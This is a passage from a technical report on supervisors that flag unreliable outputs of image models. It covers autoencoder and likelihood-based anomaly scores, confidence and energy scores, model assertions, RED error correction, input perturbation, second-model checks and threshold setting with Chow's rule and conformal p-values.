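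Detection depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. The simplest one, with a single hidden layer, came close to the variational autoencoder, detecting 72% of failures at the 5% setting and 60% at the 1% setting. A deeper one with five layers detected 56% at the 5% setting and 11% at the 1% setting. A convolutional one, designed for images, detected under 4% at the 5% setting and none at the 1% setting. A network that predicted each frame from the preceding ones detected 10% at the 5% setting. Its AUROC of 0.915 was close to the variational autoencoder's 0.924 because it ranked the windows well, but its errors rarely crossed the threshold.

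### Comparing images by their content

Reconstruction error gives every pixel the same weight, so a small object can have almost no effect on it. Suppose an unfamiliar object fills 1% of the image and the reconstruction error there is 0.3, about eight times the normal average of 0.038. The error for the whole image rises only to 0.041, far below either threshold.

A supervisor can instead use a separate encoder, a network already trained on a large, general collection of images. The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, that tend to reflect what the image shows. The supervisor stores the features of the supervised model's training images and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest stored ones. It still meets the definition of a supervisor because it uses the internal values of its own encoder, not those of the supervised model. In principle,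 this method could detect a pale runway when all the training runways were dark.

Stocco and colleagues tested an early version, the input check from a system called DeepRoad. It extracts features with VGG19, a network trained to classify everyday photographs, and reduces them to three numbers. As the anomaly score, they used an image's average distance to the nearest 500 of 3,000 stored images. At the 5% setting, this check detected 33% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 9.7% in unexpected conditions. SelfOracle detected 77%, with a false alarm rate of 11.9%, and needed much less computation.

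This is weak evidence against encoder distances in general. The team had to rebuild DeepRoad from its description because the code was unavailable, and three numbers can preserve little of what VGG19 extracts. The injected darkness and weather also changed the whole image, which suits a method based on pixel errors. Unfamiliar objects in clear weather would better test whether an encoder helps, especially a newer one trained on more varied images.

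### Why likelihood can mislead

Bishop's 1994 proposal seems more principled than any of these scores because no one has to choose which properties of an image matter. A generative model learns the probability density $p(x)$ of its training images, and the supervisor rejects an image if its density, also called its likelihood, is too low.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. They then compared its likelihoods for new CIFAR-10 images with those for SVHN's images of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where $D = 3{,}072$ is the number of values in each image. A lower value means a higher likelihood.

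The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times as high as a typical image of the kind it was trained on. A supervisor that rejected images with low likelihood would therefore reject CIFAR-10 images before house numbers.

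Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models hardly changed the result. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not favour CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single constant colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension. A supervisor that relies on likelihood might therefore rate a plain grey frame from a covered camera lens as more typical than any other input it had received.

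Nalisnick and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. Take a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Data drawn from it have an average log density of $-0.5$, leaving out a constant. Data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 stay closer to the peak, so their average is $-0.125$, which is higher. For a generative model, an approximation around the shared mean $x_0$ gives the difference in average log-likelihood between unfamiliar data $q$ and training data $p^*$:

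$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

The first factor describes the curvature of the log density and is negative near a peak. If the unfamiliar data vary less than the training data, the second factor is also negative, and the difference is positive. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance. When the team moved pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood rose, as the explanation predicts. But the team calls the approximation crude, and the full calculation covers only a simplified form of Glow.

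*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points to complexity instead. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its complexity, estimated by compressed file size, was below $-0.9$. Likelihood was therefore about as useful as file size for finding unfamiliar images. The proposed correction, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), subtracts the number of bits a general-purpose compressor needs from the number the model implies. If the compressor needs 5.5 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.5 for a house number, the scores are $3.46 - 5.5 = -2.04$ and $2.39 - 3.5 = -1.11$, so the house number correctly gets the higher anomaly score.

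This repair is one of several that compare two likelihoods. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) explains the principle behind them using the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem about choosing between two hypotheses. By this lemma, the best score compares how likely an input is among familiar data with how likely it is among unfamiliar data. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possible images. Nearly all possible images look like random noise, but real unfamiliar images seldom do. The compressor is a more realistic stand-in for unfamiliar data. Other researchers have used models of image backgrounds or of small neighbourhoods of pixels, but all of these stand-ins are still guesses about what the supervisor will encounter.

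Another explanation rests on the difference between density and probability. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. An input with a very high likelihood can be unusual in the same way, so *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) checks whether likelihoods are close to their usual value and rejects inputs for which they are too high or too low. This doesn't always work either. When Glow was trained on photographs of faces, its likelihoods for CIFAR-10 images overlapped so much with those for faces that no threshold could reliably separate them.

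Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, address the related puzzle of why generative models never produce the unfamiliar images to which they give such high likelihoods. They argue that these images lie in regions of high density but such small volume that the regions contain almost no probability. Their method combines likelihood with the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the image could vary and still be plausible to the model. It matched or surpassed the best published results for the same generative models.

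Researchers still don't agree on what causes these failures. *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental reasons unresolved, and notes that complexity can't explain failures when the familiar and unfamiliar images are equally complex. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier fixes for reducing the evidence to one or a few numbers based on the overall likelihood. Its own method uses a probabilistic circuit, a generative model made of many simple distributions, and keeps the likelihood at each node. The method judges inputs in batches, so it is better suited to detecting a change in conditions than to stopping a single bad result.

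Likelihood shouldn't be the only check until one of these repairs proves reliable on the inputs a particular system will receive. Simple measurements can catch some of its failures. For example, the edge check would reject a plain grey frame because it has no edges.

### Strange inputs that the model handles well

All these scores describe the input, and none depends on how well the supervised model can handle it. In the SelfOracle experiments, Chauffeur failed 121 times and DAVE-2 failed 196 times on the same tracks and in the same conditions. At the 5% setting, 33% of the alarms for DAVE-2 in unexpected conditions preceded a failure, but only 20% of those for Chauffeur did. The autoencoder rated the weather as equally unfamiliar for both models, but Chauffeur handled it better, so a larger share of the alarms for Chauffeur were unnecessary.

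The image-property method has the same weakness. When Dario and colleagues added slight noise to their runway images, their monitor rejected almost all of them, although the detector was still right on 68%. A higher threshold would accept more of these images, but it would also accept equally unfamiliar images that the detector gets wrong, because no threshold can separate images with the same anomaly score.

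## What can be told from the output, alone or set against the input?

The output is evidence of how a particular model handled a particular input. Suppose a runway detector receives two equally noisy images and draws a plausible box on one but puts the box in the sky on the other. A check of the input may give both images the same anomaly score, but a check of the output can reject the box in the sky. If the model is a classifier, its class probabilities are further evidence.

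### Confidence scores

The anomaly score $1-\max_i p_i$ uses only the highest class probability. Two common alternatives are the entropy, which uses all the probabilities, and the energy score, which uses the raw scores $z_i$ directly:

$$s_{\text{max}} = 1-\max_i p_i \qquad s_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -T\ln\sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely (1.10 for three classes). Energy is low when the raw scores are high. $T$ is a scaling constant, and the table uses $T=1$.

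| Raw scores | $1-\max_i p_i$ | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.064 | 0.274 | −4.07 |
| 14, 11, 10 | 0.064 | 0.274 | −14.07 |
| 1.2, 1, 0 | 0.528 | 0.999 | −1.95 |

Two outputs can have the same highest probability but different entropies. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95. If the probabilities are accurate, the answer has a 40% chance of being wrong in both cases, so the difference in entropy doesn't help to catch errors. In practice the choice of score hardly matters. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images with 92.9% accuracy and measured how well each score separated its wrong answers from its right ones. The AUROC was 0.9230 for the highest probability and 0.9233 for entropy. The test covered a single network trained once, so such a small difference doesn't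 show that either score is better.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score for finding unfamiliar inputs. With $T=1$, the two kinds of score are related by

$$\ln \max_i p_i = s_{\text{energy}} + \max_i z_i$$

Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high top raw score, which partly cancel when combined into the top probability, so the probability loses information. In one example, a familiar CIFAR-10 image and an unfamiliar image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

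Both scores were tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six collections of unfamiliar images. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the energy score detected 67% of the unfamiliar images on average, and the highest probability detected 49%. The difference in average AUROC was much smaller, 0.919 for energy against 0.909, and energy had the lower AUROC on two collections, textures and house numbers.

The more recent *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) repeated the comparison on 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 classifiers and found no advantage for energy. For house numbers, the AUROC was 0.889 with energy and 0.890 with the highest probability, and for CIFAR-100 images it was 0.853 with both. Energy was clearly worse at catching errors on ordinary images, with an average AUROC of 0.784 across four network designs and four datasets, compared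 with 0.876 for the highest probability. Kalita and Singh attribute this gap to training a new last layer on top of a frozen network, which left the scale of the raw scores in those networks uncalibrated.

A more general reason may be that classifiers usually train on a loss that depends only on the probabilities, so raw scores of 4, 1, 0 and 14, 11, 10 incur the same loss. Energy adds information about the overall level of the raw scores, but the loss does not directly fix that level. Whether the level is informative has to be tested for a given network.

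The simplest score, the highest probability in the network's output, is hard to beat for catching errors. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison by Jaeger and colleagues in which this score performed best across a wide range of datasets and networks.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Training rewards high confidence even after the network has learned the right answers. The usual loss for one training image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. If the raw scores are 4, 1 and 0 and the correct class has the 4, the loss is 0.066. Doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 leaves the answer unchanged but raises the probability from 0.936 to 0.997, which cuts the loss to 0.003. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps between the scores, and the network may produce equally wide gaps on images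 for which it has no good answer. Liu and colleagues note that confidence can become arbitrarily high far from the training data.

In tests by Kalita and Singh, one CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 92.1%. But when they ran the 14 public classifiers on images with added noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points.

Temperature scaling is the standard correction. Engineers divide the raw scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax step, choosing $T$ on labelled images so that the probabilities fit the results. With $T=2$, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability drops from 0.936 to 0.736. If about 74% of answers with this probability are right, the figure is accurate and engineers can use it in a risk calculation.

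The correction never changes which class scores highest, and it barely changes how answers rank by confidence. Kalita and Singh measured an average AUROC of 0.876 for catching errors both with and without it. A value of $T$ chosen on clear images may also be far too small for foggy ones, since the noise test suggests that overconfidence grows as images get worse.

### What a model behind an API still allows

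A supplier's interface decides which of these scores the supervisor can compute.

| What the API returns | Scores available |
|---|---|
| Raw scores for all classes | Highest probability, entropy, energy |
| Probabilities for all classes | Highest probability, entropy |
| Winning label with its probability | Highest probability |
| Winning label only | None |

A supervisor can apply temperature scaling to a full set of probabilities, because $\ln p_i$ equals $z_i$ minus a constant that is the same for every class. It divides the logarithms by $T$ and applies softmax again. But it can't recover the constant, so it can't compute the energy.

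Rounding also matters, because an API that rounds to two decimals turns both 0.996 and 0.999 into 1.00. In Kalita and Singh's tests, about 600 of every 1,000 answers had a confidence of at least 0.90, and about 15 of those were wrong. Among these high-confidence answers, the margin, which is the gap between the two highest raw scores, still separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.773. A supervisor that receives rounded probabilities would lose much of this separation.

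### Checks that need no confidence

Many outputs come without a usable probability. A steering network may return only an angle. An object detector returns a confidence for each box, but none for a pedestrian it has missed. In these cases, engineers can write rules that a correct output must satisfy.

The simplest rule is that the output must fall within a fixed range. A steering angle beyond the mechanical limit of the wheels is wrong whatever the image shows. Checking that an output is physically plausible takes a little more information. A runway 45 metres wide and 2 nautical miles away spans about 0.7° of the camera's view. If the camera spreads 60° over 2,000 pixels, the runway should be about 23 pixels wide, so the supervisor can reject a runway bounding box 100 pixels wide without examining the image.

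Other rules compare results over time. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues wrote such rules as short programs, called model assertions, in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020). An assertion takes recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means it flags no error. The idea came partly from their work on video, where a detector trained on still images kept missing cars for a moment and then detecting them again.

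A rule called flicker first matches the detector's boxes between frames so that the same car keeps its identifier. It then allows each identifier to appear or disappear at most once within a set time. A car that drives into view appears once, which the rule allows. If the detector finds a car in frames 1 and 3 but not in frame 2, the identifier disappears and reappears, so the rule raises an alarm.

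Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions, each 28 to 60 lines long including helper functions. For each assertion, they checked 50 random alarms by hand to see whether the model had made an error.

| Assertion | What raises the alarm | Alarms that were model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle vanishes briefly and returns | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle appears only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
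| Agree | A laser scanner finds a vehicle where the camera model finds none | 98% |
| ECG | A heart-rhythm classification switches and switches back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| News | A face in one TV scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |

The other alarms from flicker and appear came from mistakes in matching boxes between frames. In the street video, the assertions also caught errors that a supervisor based on confidence would have accepted, because their confidence was higher than that of about 94% of all boxes. A vanished car has no box, so the team averaged the confidence of the boxes before and after.

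These figures give the share of alarms that were justified, but not the detection rate, because nobody counted the errors that the assertions missed. The news recordings also came from segments already known to be problematic, so alarms there were more likely to be justified than in ordinary footage.

Flicker has another drawback for a supervisor that must act immediately: it can't raise an alarm until the car returns, and by then the faulty frame has already reached the rest of the system. At 30 frames a second, the delay is a fraction of a second. The driving data used for the agree assertion had only two frames a second, so a car at 50 km/h would move 7 metres between frames. Kang and colleagues considered that frame rate too low for flicker.

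The time checks miss consistent errors. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, its output doesn't flicker. The agree assertion can catch this kind of error for vehicles because it uses a different sensor. The example program counts laser boxes without a matching camera box, but not camera boxes without a matching laser box, so it would miss a case where the camera model detected a vehicle that wasn't there. Ferreira and colleagues note that such a sensor can check where an object is but is little help in checking what it is.

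Monitors can learn some of their rules, which saves engineers from writing them all. Ferreira and colleagues describe one monitor that learns the usual size of boxes in each part of the image, and another that learns where objects on a production line should be at each moment. But learned rules can also reject a correct result just because it is unusual.

### RED: learning to correct the confidence

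A supervisor can also learn from the model's past mistakes. If the model was often wrong on similar inputs when it gave similar outputs, a high confidence deserves less trust. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, built a method called RED (residual-based error detection) on this idea. It leaves the classifier unchanged and needs only its inputs and class probabilities, together with labelled examples. RED works as follows:

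1. Give each labelled example a target score $c_i$ of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong.
2. Subtract the classifier's confidence $\hat c_i$, its highest class probability, to get the residual $r_i = c_i - \hat c_i$. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 has a residual of −0.95, and a right answer with the same confidence has a residual of 0.05.
3. Train a Gaussian process to predict the residual from the input and the output together.
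4. For a new case, add the predicted residual to the classifier's confidence.

A Gaussian process predicts a value from known examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the new case. It also returns a variance, which is large when few examples resemble the case. A function called the kernel measures the resemblance. In RED, the kernel has one part for the inputs $x$ and another for the vectors of class probabilities $p$:

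$$k\big((x_i,p_i),(x_j,p_j)\big) = k_{\text{in}}(x_i,x_j) + k_{\text{out}}(p_i,p_j)$$

Each part decreases smoothly with the distance $d$ between its two arguments, in proportion to $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$. Training sets the length $\ell$ and the weight of each part. If $K$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of known examples, $k_*$ those between the new case and each known example, $k_{**}$ the kernel value of the new case with itself, and $\sigma_n^2$ allows for noise, the predicted residual and its variance are

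$$\bar r_* = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} r \qquad \mathrm{var}(r_*) = k_{**} - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

A case with one known example shows how this works. Suppose the classifier got that example wrong with a confidence of 0.95, so its residual is −0.95. Each part of the kernel has a maximum of 0.1, and the noise term is 0.05. The new case has a confidence of 0.92. Its kernel value with the known example is 0.040 for the input and 0.052 for the output, or 0.092 in total. The predicted correction is

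$$\frac{0.092}{0.2+0.05}\times(-0.95) = -0.35$$

The final score is $0.92-0.35=0.57$, so the anomaly score (1 minus the final score) rises from 0.08 to 0.43. The standard deviation is 0.41, which is large because the correction is based on a single example. A few dozen similar examples would reduce it.

For an input unlike anything in the training data, RED predicts a residual close to zero with a large variance, so the final score stays near the original confidence. This prevents arbitrary corrections, but a foggy image with a confidence of 0.94 may keep that score. To catch such images, the supervisor has to check the variance as well.

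Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 datasets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, with ten runs on each. They compared it with seven other scores and judged them mainly by average precision, which is high when most of the top-ranked cases are real errors. RED had the best average rank, 1.39, followed by the highest class probability at 2.93. RED was significantly better than the highest class probability on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none. Its advantage was smaller by AUROC, with RED significantly better on 61 datasets, significantly worse on one and not significantly different on 60.

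The gains were smaller on images. Average precision rose from 47.1% to 49.9% and from 48.8% to 52.5% for two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and from 71.8% to 73.4% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. These tests also provide little evidence about comparing the output with the image, because RED used the classifier's raw scores instead of the pixels, so both parts of the kernel measured similarity between outputs. Pixels would work poorly, since two photographs of the same object can differ at almost every pixel. Features from a separate encoder might work better, but the experiments didn't include them.

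RED's variance was good at finding strange inputs. With random noise data added to the 125 test sets, it significantly outperformed the highest probability on 101. With house numbers mixed into CIFAR-10 images, average precision rose from 83.0% to 86.3%. The variance also detected simulated adversarial inputs, though these targeted the classifier and not RED.

RED learns from the network's mistakes, so it would have nothing to learn from a network that makes none on the available examples. Qiu and Miikkulainen also train RED on the network's validation data, and suggest reserving more data if necessary. An exact Gaussian process would make training computationally heavy, since 50,000 examples require a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. RED uses an approximation that avoids this matrix. Once trained, RED needs no extra run of the supervised model.

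Other learned corrections can make the score worse. Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine the highest probability with entropy, which left the AUROC practically unchanged at 0.9235. Adding a distance computed from the network's hidden layer lowered it to 0.8814. The regression was trained on 1,000 images with only 76 errors. RED tends to fall back on the original confidence, which gives some protection against this, but a team should still compare any learned score with the highest probability before using it.

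### Altering the input

If a small, harmless change to an image changes the model's answer, the original answer was probably fragile. A supervisor can test this without the model's probabilities by sending it altered copies of the image and comparing the answers. The alteration must leave the correct answer unchanged or change it in a known way. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a steering network should return the opposite angle for a mirrored road.

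Kalita and Singh tested the idea with six mild alterations, including a 2° rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of altered copies that keep the original label, and 1 minus the average change in confidence. If five of six copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is $(0.833+0.94)/2 = 0.89$.

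On unaltered test images, this method was worse at catching errors than the model's confidence, meaning its highest probability. The AUROC was 0.819 for the method and 0.876 for confidence, in tests with four network designs and four datasets. The method runs the model seven times per image and took 8 to 15 times as long.

The reason follows from the margin $\gamma$ between the two highest raw scores. Suppose an alteration lowers the top score by $a$ and raises a rival's by $b$. The label can change only if $a+b$ is at least $\gamma$. If $\Delta$ is the vector of changes in all the raw scores, then $a+b \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \le \sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|$. A change of label therefore requires

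$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 have a margin of 3 between the top two, so the alteration has to move the scores by at least 2.12 to change the label. For scores of 1.2, 1 and 0, a movement of 0.14 can be enough. The images whose labels change are therefore mostly those with small margins, which already have low confidence. The altered copies could still add information if the scores moved further on wrong answers than on right ones with the same margin, but they hardly did (AUROC 0.515, where 0.5 is chance).

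Altered copies are more useful when something has distorted the original confidence. On images with added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring alone gave 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin, because blur removes some of the noise and so exposes answers that depended on it. This gain doesn't automatically carry over to a supervisor that has to handle unknown conditions. When Kalita and Singh trained a detector to combine consistency with confidence but left noisy images out of its training, it gained only 0.002 on them.

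Kalita and Singh found a larger benefit against adversarial inputs. In one standard attack, which changes each pixel value by less than 1% of its range, the model's confidence on the attacked images was so high that its highest probability separated them from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.37, worse than chance. The consistency score reached 0.83. An attacker who knows about the check can also aim for a stable answer. When this aim was given a high weight in an attack that could change each pixel twice as much, the AUROC of the consistency score fell to 0.09. Only 6% of those attacks still changed the model's answer, but Kalita and Singh didn't try stronger ones.

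With the same extra computation, the supervisor can average the probabilities from several copies of the image instead of measuring how much the answers differ. On the 14 public CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies raised the AUROC for catching errors to 0.939, from 0.920 with the original image alone. It brought no improvement on another group of 13 networks.

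Altering the input doesn't expose an error when the model gives the altered copies the same wrong label. On a set of retinal scans, four networks were only 62% to 65% accurate, yet they kept their label on more than 91% of altered copies. Drusen, one of the diseases, made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognised it in only 12% of cases, and its wrong answers were as stable as any others.

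*RAT* (2025) uses the size of the smallest input alteration that changes the model's answer as its confidence score. It reports that this score works better than the model's highest output probability on many benchmarks. It finds the alteration with the fast gradient sign method, which computes how each pixel affects the model's loss. That requires the model's weights, so a supervisor that can access the model only through an API can't use it in this form.

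### Asking a second model

A second, separately built model can run on the same input, and the supervisor raises an alarm if the two answers differ. This works even if both models return only a label. For language models, a related check compares several answers the same model gives to one prompt.

Suppose a supervisor rejects an answer whenever a second model disagrees with the supervised model. Both are ten-class classifiers that are right 93% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the supervised model is wrong, the second model gives the same wrong label less than 1% of the time, so the supervisor detects over 99% of the errors. It also rejects 7% of the correct answers, because the second model is wrong on those. If the second model instead repeats half of the supervised model's errors, with the same wrong labels, the supervisor can detect at most half of the errors.

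The benefit of redundancy depends on how much the two models differ in design and training. Kalita and Singh combined five classifiers that differed only in their last layer. Averaging their probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.854 for catching errors, compared with 0.851 for one of them alone. Because the five classifiers had so much in common, this result is little evidence of how much a second model with its own data and design would help.

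*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) covers systems that learn only much later whether a decision was right. It describes disagreement between two models as less prone to false alarms than signals from a single model, because both models should still agree when conditions change in a way that doesn't affect the decision. The paper also warns that retraining the second model can take weeks or months, during which that model may be out of date.

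Disagreement can also show when a model needs retraining. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use it to monitor whether a deployed model has deteriorated. They tested their method, D3M, on standard benchmarks and a large hospital dataset, and report few false alarms when the data change without harming performance. D3M assesses the model's overall performance, whereas a supervisor must judge each result, and a model that performs well overall can still be wrong about one patient.

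A second model of the same size roughly doubles the computation, though the two can run in parallel if the hardware allows it. A smaller model needs less, but its mistakes become false alarms. If it is right only 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the first model's, the supervisor will reject a fifth of the correct answers.

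## How is the alarm threshold set?

The threshold is hard to choose because designers cannot collect failures from conditions they have not foreseen. If they had a representative sample of future failures, they could try every threshold on it and keep the one with the best balance of detections and false alarms. Suppose instead that a team has only 500 failures from night driving, all with anomaly scores above 0.6, and sets the threshold at 0.5. The supervisor will catch all 500, but it will miss failures in fog if they score around 0.4.

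### Using only false alarms

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, set the threshold from the false alarm rate alone, and the detection rate follows from that threshold. Designers usually have plenty of ordinary labelled data, so they can measure how often a given threshold rejects a correct answer. They decide on a tolerable false alarm rate and choose the threshold that gives this rate on validation data kept out of training. With 10,000 correct answers and a tolerable rate of 1%, the threshold goes between the 100th and 101st highest scores.

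Weiss and Tonella tried this on four image tasks: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The system never uses a rejected answer, so they measured accuracy only on accepted answers and reported it with coverage. The table gives their results for a supervisor that uses the highest softmax probability. The corrupted images had changes such as altered colours or backgrounds. They set every threshold using ordinary images.

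| Test images | Accuracy without supervisor | Accuracy, 1% setting | Coverage, 1% setting | Accuracy, 10% setting | Coverage, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 96% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 88% |
| Digits, corrupted | 74% | 84% | 82% | 96% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 82% | 83% | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 82% | 83% | 98% | 89% | 81% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 81% | 90% | 89% | 97% | 75% |
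| Traffic signs, corrupted | 79% | 90% | 85% | 97% | 70% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74% | 77% | 95% | 84% | 79% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 50% | 61% | 79% | 75% | 54% |

The supervisor raised accuracy in every row, though sometimes by only one point. On corrupted digits, the network got 26 of every 100 images wrong. With the threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate, the supervisor let only about 2 of those errors through, but it also rejected about 28 of the 74 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 38%. On ordinary digits the rate was about 9%. So a false alarm rate measured on ordinary data may not hold once conditions change.

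To compare supervisors by a single number, Weiss and Tonella take the harmonic mean of the accuracy $A$ on accepted answers and the coverage $C$:

$$S_1 = \frac{2AC}{A+C}$$

On corrupted digits, the S-score is higher at the 1% setting (0.83) than at the 10% setting (0.64), even though the 1% setting is looser and lets through 13 errors per 100 images instead of 2. Choosing the threshold by this score would be odd in a safety-critical system. The formula also has a version with unequal weights, but somebody has to choose them.

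They also compared ten other scores, including several based on ensembles of separately trained networks, and none was best on every task. One ensemble score, the share of networks that disagree with the chosen answer, makes the threshold harder to set because it can take only a few values. The same problem arises if a supervisor counts how many of six altered copies of an image keep their label. If at least one copy changes label for 4% of correctly classified images, and at least two do for 1.5%, the designers can choose a false alarm rate of 4% or 1.5%, but nothing in between.

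### Chow's rule: using costs

None of this settles what false alarm rate is tolerable. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimal rule for rejecting answers, which derives the threshold from costs if the chance of error is known. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is wrong, $C_e$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and $C_r$ the cost of rejecting one. Correct answers cost nothing. Accepting the answer costs $pC_e$ on average and rejecting it costs $C_r$, so the supervisor should reject when

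$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If having a person check a case costs €2 and an error costs €100, the threshold is a 2% chance of error. Accepting an answer with a 1% chance of being wrong costs €1 on average, so it should go through, but accepting one with a 5% chance costs €5 on average, so a person should check it.

The supervisor only needs to determine which side of the threshold $p$ is on, so confidence scores need to be accurate mainly near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with a cost ratio of 0.2. The rule accepts the positive class if its probability is above 0.8, so the decision is the same at 0.88 and 0.96.

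Errors often differ in severity. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) allows for this with the rule that an output should be rejected when its expected loss exceeds the loss from rejecting it. Suppose that rejecting an output hands control to the driver, with a loss of 20, while driving into an obstacle has a loss of 1,000 and braking for an obstacle that isn't there has a loss of 10. If "lane clear" has a 6.4% chance of being wrong, its expected loss is 64, so the supervisor should reject it. With the same chance of error, "obstacle" has an expected loss of only 0.64, so the supervisor should accept it.

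Harms can be hard to compare, for example if one is measured in injuries and the other in minutes of delay. The designers can then limit the error rate among accepted answers and maximise coverage, or require a minimum coverage and minimise the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a threshold on expected loss, although cases exactly at the threshold may need a random choice. The ten results from the start of this report, five acceptable and five unwanted, illustrate both options. If at most 20% of accepted results may be wrong, the threshold goes between 0.15 and 0.20, and coverage is 50%. If coverage must be at least 60%, the threshold goes between 0.20 and 0.35, and a third of the accepted results are wrong.

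All three versions need a good estimate of the chance of error, or at least a correct ranking of cases by expected loss. Both are hard to get in unfamiliar conditions. With overconfidence as large as Kalita and Singh measured on noisy images, a stated error chance of 2% might really be closer to 40%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* cites Chow's work when discussing the rejection of ambiguous inputs, not novel ones.

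### Conformal p-values

Designers who don't trust the probabilities can still control how often normal cases raise an alarm. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works with any anomaly score. The designers first compute scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for $n$ normal cases that they didn't use to build the score. These are the calibration data. The supervisor then ranks each new score $s$ among them:

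$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The numerator of $p$ is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one. A small $p$ means that few normal cases look as strange as the new case. The supervisor rejects the new case if $p$ is at most a chosen level $\alpha$.

Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and $\alpha$ is 1%. If 30 of the scores are at least as high as the new one, then $p = 31/1000 = 0.031$, and the supervisor accepts the case. If only 4 are, then $p = 0.005$, and it raises an alarm. It raises an alarm whenever at most 9 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, so the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score.

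A new normal case raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$, provided it is exchangeable with the calibration data. Exchangeable means that every order of the 1,000 cases, including the new one, is equally likely. The new case is therefore equally likely to have any rank by score, and has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among the top ten. This holds for any score distribution, whereas SelfOracle's threshold relied on a fitted gamma curve. However, $p$ can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, so a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration scores.

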